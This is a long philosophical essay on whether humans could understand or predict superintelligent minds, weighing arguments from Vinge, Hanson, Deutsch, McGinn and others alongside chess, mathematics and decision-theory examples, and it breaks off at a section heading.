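In his 1998 commentary, Hanson took Vinge's comparison to assume that creatures stand on a single ladder of intelligence, and that none can understand anything about a creature much higher up. He thought the sciences of mind gave little support to this view. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. They presumably don't understand snails either, though snails are no higher on the ladder.

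Hanson argued that our ancestors took the decisive step when they acquired general language. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones. A honeybee can dance to show other bees roughly how far away food is and in which direction, but it cannot use the dance to report that there was food yesterday, or that there would have been food if it had rained. An English speaker can state all of these and describe the dance as well. A mind with a general language can take in a description of almost anything, including another mind, and how well it understands that mind depends mostly on what it knows about minds in general. Hanson allowed that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to doubt that people could develop those concepts or learn them from someone else.

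One of Hanson's own examples suggests that language is not enough. He wrote that even some very stupid computer systems could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and that Cyc needed much less detail than most. Cyc was a long-running project to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday facts in formal logic. Its formal language could state nearly any fact, but after decades of work it still could not understand an ordinary newspaper as well as a teenager can. Understanding may require a general language, but it also requires something else, and people may have only a limited amount of it.

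Hanson accepted that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but he denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit, since groups understand things that no single member does. The psychologist William James had raised a problem for this view in 1890. If twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, he argued, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence, however hard each man thinks of his word. Engineers can divide up the work on an airliner because one of them can understand the wing without knowing much about the engines, but an idea can't be divided this way if understanding it means seeing how all its parts affect one another at once.

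### Whether there is a ladder

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the ladder for a different reason. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. Ranking two minds on one scale requires deciding how much each kind of task counts, which they argue is always arbitrary.

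Suppose a person scores 8 out of 10 at finding her way around a strange city and 2 at mental arithmetic, while a machine scores 3 and 9. If navigation counts for 70 percent of the total and arithmetic for 30 percent, the person gets 6.2 and the machine 4.8. If we swap the weights, the person gets 3.8 and the machine 7.2. Neither weighting is correct, so there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

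This doesn't completely rule out the ladder. If the machine scored 9 on both tasks, it would rank higher under any weights. A superintelligence, by definition, beats the best human minds in nearly every field, so it would rank above people on almost any scale. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with subhuman ability at others and makes errors that few people would make. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines and people are built differently. And even a mind that is better at everything need not be incomprehensible. A teacher may be better than a pupil at every school task and still be able to explain all of them to the pupil.

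If we reject the ladder, the proponent loses the goldfish comparison but may gain a different argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe familiarity as a matter of degree. Dogs think more like us than octopuses do, and we struggle even to work out what an octopus is trying to achieve. They suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will miss what it is doing. In his 1998 replies, Vinge thought people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for "just another force of nature". On this view, people would have trouble following such a mind because it was so different, whether or not it was also greater.

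Image-recognition programs are a small example of systems that use information their makers can't perceive. Researchers can alter a photograph of a strawberry so slightly that people see no change, yet a program will call it a toy poodle. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to patterns that help to sort images but that people can't see, although critics had used such mistakes to argue that the programs had learned nothing about strawberries. The researchers discovered this through ordinary experiments and explained it in ordinary English, which suggests that strangeness alone need not make a mind impossible for people to understand.

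### What a universal machine can do

Sullivan, in the 1998 exchange, offered a more general reason to think that people could follow any mind. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a Turing machine can be universal, meaning that it can imitate every other Turing machine. Given a coded description of another machine and that machine's input, it produces the same output the other machine would have. Sullivan observed that people with paper and patience seem able to act as universal machines too. He compared the difference between a superintelligence and a person to the difference between a computer with a lot of memory and one with very little. He had seen no evidence that a greater mind would differ from ours in kind, as any computer differs from a wristwatch.

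Sullivan pictured human knowledge as a branching tree growing inside a square that contains every truth. A newborn superintelligence might find every branch obvious. It could then add several more layers of branches, but these would still be inside the same square, and a person with enough time and desire could probably learn them. Sullivan concluded that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he called this conclusion "very vague" and added that he might never know if he was wrong.

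Turing proved that a universal machine can carry out any computation that some Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with unlimited time and paper could therefore do, step by step, anything that a superintelligence running on a computer does. It doesn't follow that the person could finish within a lifetime, or that she would understand what she had done.

Suppose that a superintelligence offers an argument with a trillion steps. A reader who checked one step every second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to finish, or about 95,000 if she worked eight hours a day. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would finish in under 17 minutes. A million readers who divided the argument equally could finish in less than 12 days, but none of them would have followed the whole argument, just as none of James's twelve men, who are each told one word of a sentence,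 knows the whole sentence.

Yudkowsky had denied that working through steps in this way would count as understanding, and a game of chess shows why. Turing wrote a chess program before any machine could run it, and in 1952 he played a game against a colleague, working through the instructions by hand at about half an hour a move. A clerk who had never heard of chess could have followed the same instructions and produced the same moves without learning that he was playing a game, what a good move was, or that he had an opponent.

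Sullivan granted that some ideas might be too big for a human mind to hold, and in a later message he said that people might understand a superintelligence in detail only when it was too late to be any use. He compared people to an old computer processor trying to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day. He still counted this as understanding. But the moderate claim is about what people will in fact understand, so someone who defends it could accept everything in his example.

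Nielsen attacked Sullivan's argument by pointing out that two universal machines can compute the same things, but one may need vastly more equipment. His example was a quantum computer, which stores information in quantum systems called qubits. A complete description of 300 qubits generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. An ordinary computer that worked from such a description could not fit inside the universe. Nielsen called his own argument plausible but not watertight, since nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't find a shortcut. If they can't, and if the brain is also an ordinary computer, there are processes that no human brain could follow in detail.

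Hanson asked whether this was the kind of incomprehensibility that mattered, since people were already learning a good deal about quantum computers without having one to experiment on. Nielsen agreed that it was not, though he thought his example still refuted Sullivan's thesis. He pointed to the mathematician Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. As far as anyone knows, no human could follow its operations in detail on a large number, yet a human devised it and proved that it works.

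The principle can be tried on the number 15. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a length of 4. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by any known method, so a quantum computer is needed to find it. People understand why the method gives the right answer, although they could never trace what happens inside the machine. Sullivan was therefore wrong about following every step, but a proponent can't treat people's inability to do so as proof that they will not understand.

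### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes the bolder claim that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand an explanation of anything that anyone can explain. He compares this ability to the development of numerals. The Romans had to invent new symbols to write much larger numbers, but we can write any whole number with the digits 0 to 9 because a digit's place determines its value. Twenty digits would let us write some numbers more briefly, but they wouldn't let us write any number that we can't write now. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump, so another intelligence might be faster or have more memory, but it could not understand anything that we could not. People can use computers to make up for what they lack in speed or memory.

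This goes beyond Turing's result, which is about carrying out instructions. The clerk who plays chess without knowing it shows that carrying out instructions is not the same as explaining. Deutsch must also assume that one either has the ability to create explanations in full or lacks it. Numerals are designed to have that property, and any schoolchild can check that they do. But nobody has a comparable description of how people arrive at explanations, so nobody can check whether the assumption is true of people.

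Deutsch's allowance for help from computers also makes his thesis less useful against Vinge. If computers only store notes and do sums, a person remains much as she is now. If they come to do most of the thinking, Deutsch may be right that the person and computers together understand everything, but together they are a greater-than-human intelligence of a kind Vinge listed in 1993. The moderate claim is about people as they are now, so this would not refute it.

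Deutsch argues that anyone who believes other minds can understand things we can't, even with computers to help us, believes that the world is not explicable, much like people who believe in the supernatural. This doesn't follow, because the world would be explicable if a superintelligence could explain it to its equals, even if people never understood the explanation.

### Cognitive closure

McGinn defended that possibility in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp that property. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to us. A property can exist even if a mind is closed to it. For example, a creature that can't form the concept of an electron still has electrons in its body.

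McGinn's main case was consciousness. He supposed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but argued that people cannot grasp this property, although another kind of mind might find it unremarkable. In his view, introspection shows people their experiences but nothing about the brain. Their senses and instruments show only things arranged in space, and no arrangement of cells looks like an explanation of pain. He also thought scientists could not infer the property, because anything they introduced to explain their observations of the brain would be more of the same physical kind.

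Many philosophers reject the argument. One common objection is that scientists have often formed concepts unlike anything they observed, such as fields and curved space, and McGinn has to explain why they couldn't do so here. Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey understands neither the questions about electrons nor the answers, so it is never baffled, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces experience. His point removes the comparison with monkeys, but it doesn't show that people could understand the answer, since a child who asks why a chess player resigned may not follow the reply.

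In a 2017 paper, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguished between being unable to represent a fact at all and being able to represent it accurately without finding it intuitive. Defenders of closure tend to conflate the two. Quantum mechanics is an example of a theory we can represent but don't find intuitive. Physicists can state it and use it to design lasers, but many say they can't picture what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry argue that a fact we can't grasp intuitively may still be one we can represent, because people extend their minds with mathematics, instruments and the work of others. If they are right, people could in time write down much of what a superintelligence knew. The proponent could still expect most of it to be at least as unintuitive as quantum mechanics.

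Cognitive closure would support the moderate claim if it applied to what superhuman minds worked on. But McGinn argued for closure about a particular problem, and his reasons, which came from how people learn about brains and experiences, don't carry over to engineering or economics. A machine could do very important work in those fields that involved no property beyond human understanding.

Vinge argued from intuition that superhuman thought would differ from ours in kind. He apologised that several of his supporting points depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly an analogy with computer systems spread over many machines. To picture a superhuman whose self-aware part is no deeper than a person, he borrowed the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's model of the mind as a society of simple agents that are not themselves intelligent. A superhuman might contain a far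 more complicated society, with an unremarkable agent at the top that makes decisions based on what the others send it.

Sullivan thought large companies already work like this. In one of the messages by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that a chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but bases decisions on "superhuman levels of prior processing". People can talk to the executive and understand most of what she says. But if they ask why she trusts a forecast, she may be able to say only that the analysts have been right before. Vinge's apex agent would give similar answers. A person might find it easy to talk to and still learn little about why its decisions were good, because the agent itself wouldn't know.

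### Learning from a chess program

Chess gives some evidence about whether experts can learn what a stronger mind knows. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from the program that were new to human players and teach them to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

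The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from the inferior ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players, and if it could be taught. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained another version of the program on examples of it and checked whether that version chose better moves.

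Each grandmaster first tried to solve positions that illustrated some of these ideas. They then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first, and their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is evidence that top players can learn at least some ideas from a program that none of them could beat. It is weak evidence about superintelligence. The study had only four players, with a few dozen positions each, and no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The researchers had also removed the ideas that they could not teach to another program, and those may be the ones that people would find hardest. And a player who makes the right move more often may not be able to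 explain why it is right. Still, all four players improved, which we would not expect if people could understand stronger minds no better than goldfish understand people.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians can more clearly separate knowing that something is true from knowing why. A reader can check a proof by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, without seeing where the argument is going, and so can a computer. To understand the proof, she has to see what makes it work, well enough to explain it to a student or adapt the idea to another problem. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the unease over the first computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

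People can know that a result is true without knowing why. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Their computers showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 and impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and someone reading one byte a second would need more than six million years to finish it. A second program checked it. Nobody can say why the answer is 7,825 and not some other number, except that the computers went through the cases. But everyone in the field understands how the search worked, and each step is trivial, so the proof is beyond human reading only because of its length.

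AI systems began producing original proofs in larger numbers in 2026, and some of the first of these proofs solved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a proof for problem 728 on a public list of these problems, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then wrote an account of the argument for human readers. So mathematicians had good reason to believe the result before most of them knew how the proof worked, and they were able to learn that afterwards.

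Problem 1196 on the same list is a better test, because the AI's proof used an idea that looked odd to specialists. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, and the sum of 1/(a log a) over every member a, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős and two colleagues asked in the 1960s whether this sum must be at most slightly above 1 when every member of the set is large. In its proof, the AI gave each power of a prime a weight equal to the logarithm of that prime and gave every other number a weight of zero, a choice that at first seemed unmotivated.

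The weights turned out to express the familiar fact that every number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The weights of all the numbers that divide n add up to log n. For example, the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The weights of 2 and 4 are both log 2, the weight of 3 is log 3, and the others are zero. The total is log 2 + log 2 + log 3, which is log 12. Once mathematicians had seen this, they could explain why the proof avoided difficulties that had blocked the usual approach. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, discussed the idea at length. He had long suspected that mathematicians use probability in number theory in a needlessly complicated way, and the new trick may help to simplify the general theory. One verdict from the discussion was that the idea was clever rather than original.

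Specialists had failed for decades to find this proof, but they could understand it when they saw it. Hanson would have predicted this, and it is evidence against the view that experts can't understand a result they were unable to find themselves. It is weaker evidence about minds much greater than ours. The systems of 2026 had learned mathematics from human writing, so it is unsurprising that their proofs used human concepts. Mathematicians are also more likely to discuss proofs they can follow.

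Mathematics could also provide evidence for the moderate claim. Suppose an AI system produced a proof of moderate length that passed every computer check, but specialists who studied it for years with the system's help still could not explain why it worked. Unlike with the 200-terabyte proof, length would not explain their failure. The proofs of problems 728 and 1196 did not provide such evidence.

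## What can be predicted without understanding

Mathematicians could trust the proof of problem 728 before most of them understood it. Similarly, people might be able to predict a good deal about superhuman minds even if those minds were as hard to follow as the moderate claim says.

### The event horizon argument

The argument for the event horizon thesis that Yudkowsky illustrated with Deep Blue still allows many predictions, as the LessWrong contributors who presented it noted. It seems to rule out prediction without understanding because anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do could do the same, and so would be as intelligent as it is.

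Someone who can't predict every choice may still predict some. A chess program whose king is in check sometimes has only one legal move, and a beginner can predict that move with certainty. People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so no mind could surprise them by playing better. The argument also applies only to people who work unaided. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, says that the makers of a superhuman chess program give up only their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". Anyone with a second copy of the program can run it to see the moves.

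More importantly, the argument is about choices, not their results. If people know what a superintelligence is trying to bring about, they can predict that it will probably succeed, even if they have no idea how.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

A person who has never learned how chess pieces move can still predict how well a player will score against an opponent. The Elo rating system does this with a formula that uses only the players' ratings and includes nothing about openings or tactics. A player's expected score in a game is E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the players have equal ratings, E is 0.5 for each. For a player who leads by 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

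You can be sure of a chess game's result without being sure of the moves, even though the moves determine the result. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how. Suppose you are a fair club player, and before each of Deep Blue's moves you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue chooses its own moves at random, using your probabilities. In any given position, you have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

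Suppose that in each position you assign a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look like terrible blunders. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of playing at least one of them over 40 moves. Deep Blue might play such a move too, but then you should suspect that you have missed something, because Deep Blue chose the move based on calculations that favoured it. RandomBlue's choice is no evidence that the move is good.

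Your beliefs about single moves therefore leave out part of what you know. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is possible because nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. The rules determine which side wins from any position if both sides play perfectly. You don't know most of these results, and a stronger player knows more of them than you do, so you learn about one from each of its surprising moves.

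In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what he was predicting when he called Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a highly intelligent player. He would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because in both cases his guess would be the best move he could find himself. But if the two played each other, he would expect Kasparov to win, and if Kasparov kept losing, he would have to change his mind. So a belief about a mind can be testable even when one can't follow that mind's reasoning.

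### What the chess example takes for granted

These predictions depend on knowing what the players want. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at every point, you can work out where it will probably end up. Knowing how likely Kasparov is to make each move isn't enough to predict the result of his games, because you also need to know that he is trying to win. If someone had secretly set a chess program to lose, spectators who relied on its rating would confidently predict the wrong result.

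People know the goal of a chess program because its programmers chose it. They may not know the goal of a superintelligence, and then the prediction that it will get what it wants is almost useless, because any outcome would fit it. But people can sometimes infer part of what a designer wanted without knowing the final goal. Another example from LessWrong is a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. Explorers who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in it could infer that a capable designer had wanted to move fluids and electricity efficiently. They could infer this because some of the same means are useful for very different goals.

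Chess also has fixed rules. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do in a game, but she knows it won't reach out and tip over the board, to use an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*. A superintelligence acting in the world wouldn't be limited to a short list of legal moves. To win an argument with a government, it might persuade the ministers, buy the newspapers or do something no one has thought of yet.

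Players also start a game of chess with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses estimates that AlphaZero has a rating of about 3,500 and that a pawn is worth about 200 points. By these estimates, a queen is worth roughly ten pawns, so AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then have an expected score of 0.997 against it. The calculation is rough, because a much stronger player can set traps and win back the lost material. But it gives a reason not to predict that the more intelligent side will win any contest, whatever it starts with.

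The Elo formula also doesn't help much when both sides are superhuman. Two players rated 3,500 each have an expected score of 0.5, just like two equally rated beginners. If two superintelligences wanted incompatible things, people watching couldn't predict the moves or the winner.

### Limits on any mind

The laws of nature are the world's closest equivalent to the rules of chess, and Nielsen relied on them in his 1998 commentary. He thought Vinge's conception of the Singularity needed three separate hypotheses. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that within a few decades machines will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that people will be unable to predict what happens beyond that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless.

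Nielsen found the Dominant AI Hypothesis highly questionable, because very intelligent beings may not want to run everything or be able to. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. People and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, and they mostly live in different niches. Machines might likewise dominate a niche that people hardly use, in which case large parts of human life would stay about as predictable as they are now.

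Even if machines will one day do whatever physics allows, people don't yet know what it allows, and they can learn more without waiting for the machines. For example, the special theory of relativity, which Einstein proposed in 1905, implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. Physicists have other reasons to reject both possibilities, so a superintelligence could very likely do neither.

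Nielsen's more recent example is the discovery in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof needs only a line or two of algebra. Suppose that a copier turns the state 0 into 00 and the state 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics also allows combinations such as 0 + 1, and a device's output for a combination must be the sum of its outputs for the parts. Given 0 + 1, the copier must therefore produce 00 + 11. But two copies of 0 + 1 would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), or 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, so the copier fails. Physicists had known all the facts in this proof since the 1920s, but took more than fifty years to notice what followed from them.

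Computer science sets limits too. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, and a program can usually work out its output quickly by going through the operations in order. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, the program receives only a short set of rules for generating the circuit. If the rules label each operation with 100 binary digits, the circuit can have 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or about 10³⁰. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 40,000 years to go through them. Computer scientists have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve all such problems efficiently. Nielsen wrote that the proof extends to quantum computers, but this is widely expected and not yet proved.

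Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, used pinball to describe a limit on prediction. Each time the ball hits a disk, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Nobody can locate the ball to within less than an atom's width at the start, so no mind could predict its path any further.

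A mind may be able to control something it can't predict. For example, a person who can't predict where a ball will go can still pick it up and put it where she likes. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that better minds gain less and less from trying to predict chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. They could still predict the statistics, such as how often the ball will end up on the left.

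Physicists could be wrong about the laws, but a new theory can also rule out things the old one allowed, as relativity did when it set a maximum speed that Newton's physics lacked. Anyone who accepts even one of these limits with some confidence has rejected the strong claim, because she is applying present reasoning to the world after the Singularity. The limits count much less against the weak claim. Nielsen admitted that they were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics. Forecasters had already found these hard to predict in the twentieth century, when only humans were involved.

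### Forecasts from goals and from survival

Bostrom was more confident in 1998 about what superhuman minds would do. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years. Vinge had suggested that people see no sign of alien civilisations because such civilisations are too strange to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, presumably because an expanding civilisation would be hard to miss however strangely it thought.

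Like the inference from the alien pipes, this prediction relies on the fact that most ambitious goals need matter and energy. Bostrom mentioned the possibility of a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. It would have as much reason to expand as one whose goal was to maximise happiness. But a mind with a small goal, such as proving one theorem, might stop once it had the proof.

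His other predictions depended on the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, so he thought people could influence the result. He argued that if the builders make no serious mistake, the superintelligence will have the values they gave it and enough power to make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and predict that the world will settle into the state that best satisfies one of them. He added that even someone who knew which value that would be might find it hard to work out what the state would look like.

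This argument has the same form as the chess argument, with the builders' values in place of checkmate, so it depends on how well the forecaster knows the goal. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky expected at the time that superintelligent minds would work out for themselves what was worth doing, and he thought it dangerous to give them arbitrary goals. If he was right, a forecaster would learn very little from surveying the builders' values. Bostrom replied, in effect, that people expect intelligent beings to rebel because of what they know about human psychology, which a machine might not share.

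Finney compared people with butterflies and cockroaches, asking only whether the insects' simple expectations hold for people, and extended the comparison to ants. In the messages by Finney and colleagues, he suggested that Hanson's forecasts based on selection and evolution might be among the simple conclusions people could draw about posthumans. Bostrom thought that if several independent minds competed, economics would predict part of their behaviour.

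Finney's examples are biased, though, because he chose insects that have lived successfully alongside people. In the 1870s, the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, but it was extinct by the early 1900s, probably because settlers had ploughed the river valleys where it laid its eggs. The locusts could not have predicted the ploughing from their own experience. The comparison with insects is therefore good evidence that lesser minds can be right about greater ones, but it gives little reason to expect them to be right about what matters most to themselves.

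### Equal probabilities

Nielsen proposed that an event is predictable, at least to some extent, if people don't assign the same probability to every possible outcome. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but people had good reason to think Bill Clinton much more likely to win than Bob Dole. On this definition, the future after a Singularity would be completely unpredictable only if all possibilities were equally probable.

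The difficulty with giving every possibility an equal probability is that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing considers two futures, one in which humans survive and one in which they die out. She puts the chance of extinction at 1/2. A colleague who knows equally little divides survival into two cases, depending on whether humans are still in charge. He now has three futures, so he puts the chance of extinction at 1/3.

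Porter suggested in 1998 listing the questions on which Singularity scenarios differ and making a table with one cell for every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. If all were equally probable, a scenario that specified all ten answers would have a probability of about 0.1 percent, and an eleventh question would halve the probability of each cell. Porter meant the table as a stimulus to thought, and it works well for that, but counting its cells doesn't give probabilities.

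The problem also arises for quantities. Suppose Bostrom's wave of expansion travels at between half the speed of light and the speed of light. It will reach a star 100 light years away after between 100 and 200 years. If all arrival times in that range are equally probable, the chance that it arrives within 150 years is 1/2. But to arrive within 150 years, the wave must travel at no less than two thirds of the speed of light. If all speeds are equally probable, the chance of that is 2/3. The speed determines the arrival time, so the two answers can't both be right, and complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer either.

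Under Nielsen's definition, the same beliefs can even make the future count as both predictable and unpredictable. The forecaster who gives survival and extinction 1/2 each regards the future as unpredictable. If she then divides survival into two cases of 1/4 each, her probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are unequal, so the future counts as predictable, although she hasn't learned anything. A person must choose how to divide the possible futures before saying they are all equally probable, and choosing well takes some knowledge of the subject.

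### The catch-all hypothesis

A better way to express ignorance is to admit that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. Philosophers of science do this by adding a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. A forecaster can then work out how much difference the catch-all hypothesis makes.

Let c be the probability she gives to the catch-all, and let p be the probability of some event if the truth is on her list. The listed possibilities contribute p(1 − c) to the event's overall probability. The catch-all contributes nothing if the event would be impossible under it, and c if the event would be certain. She doesn't know how probable the event would be under the catch-all, so she can only say that the overall probability lies between p(1 − c) and p(1 − c) + c.

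Suppose the event is humanity's survival to the year 2200, p is 0.8 and c is 0.3. The lower limit is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the upper limit is 0.86. This range is wide, but someone deciding whether to start a project that makes sense only if humans will probably survive could still go ahead, because the lower limit is above 0.5. The same is true for any c below 0.375, the value at which the lower limit falls to 0.5.

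The width of the range is always c. If c is 1, the probability lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing on the list affects the answer. This is the strong claim expressed as a probability, though the question about survival still has to make sense. The weak claim is only that c will be larger for forecasts that reach past the Singularity than for forecasts of the same length today.

The strong claim causes trouble in practice even if it is only nearly true. If c is 0.9, the range runs from 0.08 to 0.98, which few people could base a decision on. A critic who shows that c must be below 1 has shown that present reasoning has some bearing on the answer, but not that it has enough to be useful. The right value of c depends partly on how often people's lists have left out the truth in the past.

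The range can also be too cautious, because some predictions hold for unlisted possibilities as well as listed ones. If nothing can travel faster than light, nothing will do so in a future that nobody has imagined. A forecaster who is 99 percent sure of this limit has no reason to become much less sure because her list of social and political futures is incomplete, unless she thinks the unlisted futures are likely to involve new physics. She can be nearly certain that signals from distant stars won't travel faster than light, even if she has no idea who will own the factories.

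### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Steele and Stefánsson, two philosophers who study decisions, argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that to understand the catch-all "every other way the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those she can't put into words. They doubt that anyone has this. They also point out that many people never suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete. When Icelanders built their first hydroelectric plant in 1904, they had no idea that burning coal instead would have done more to warm the planet. They chose well by today's standards, but didn't know one of the best reasons for their choice.

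Steele and Stefánsson allow a more modest "subjective catch-all" for people who suspect that they have missed something. It stands only for the possibilities that a person thinks she may have left out. Such suspicions are ordinary. For example, part of the appeal of an arts festival is the chance to discover artists one has never heard of, and people can still decide whether to go.

Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might think the plan would do good under every possibility she can describe and still reject it because she fears the ones she can't. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, the describable outcomes are worth 10 on average, and she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.3 and an average value of −30. The plan's expected value is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so she should refuse. If she valued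 the unknown outcomes at −20, the total would be +1 and she should accept. We can therefore infer something from her decision about how she regards possibilities she can't describe.

Standard decision theory doesn't cover such cases. According to a review of Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, the theory's prescriptions apply only to agents who are logically omniscient and fully aware. Chess players are aware of all the legal moves, but they aren't logically omniscient because they can't work out all the consequences of the rules. Someone trying to predict what follows the Singularity may be neither fully aware nor logically omniscient.

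The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to a future in which people stay in control and 40 percent to one in which machines take over. She then thinks of a third, in which people and machines merge, and gives it 25 percent. She should split the remaining 75 percent in the old ratio of 3 to 2, which gives the first two futures 45 and 30 percent.

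The rule is sensible when the new idea has no bearing on the old comparison, but Steele and Stefánsson show that it fails otherwise. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. That would explain both the visit and the lie, so an affair now looks much less likely compared with innocent friendship. You could reasonably go from favouring the affair by 4 to 1 to favouring friendship by 4 to 1.

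In science too, a new idea can change people's answers to questions they already understood. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. Once physicists learned of it and accepted it, they changed their minds about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light. Steele and Stefánsson think we are unlikely to find any general rule, because a new idea can alter the relations between old ones in ways that depend on its content.

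A forecaster who puts the chance of human survival between 0.56 and 0.86 is therefore describing her opinion today, which could later move outside that range. If a superintelligence pointed out a possibility that no human had considered, she might reasonably lower her estimate to 0.05 immediately, and she can't say in advance what that possibility would be.

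## Whether past predictions and events form a fair comparison

A forecaster who can't list everything that might follow a Singularity can still ask how similar predictions have turned out. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and bases her forecast on what happened in them. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the present case instead. If nothing resembles the Singularity, it seems to have no reference class, and only the inside view is left. In 2005 Yudkowsky argued that this was true of the arrival of AI, and Hanson replied that even predictions of unique events have a track record.

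### Where the outside view works

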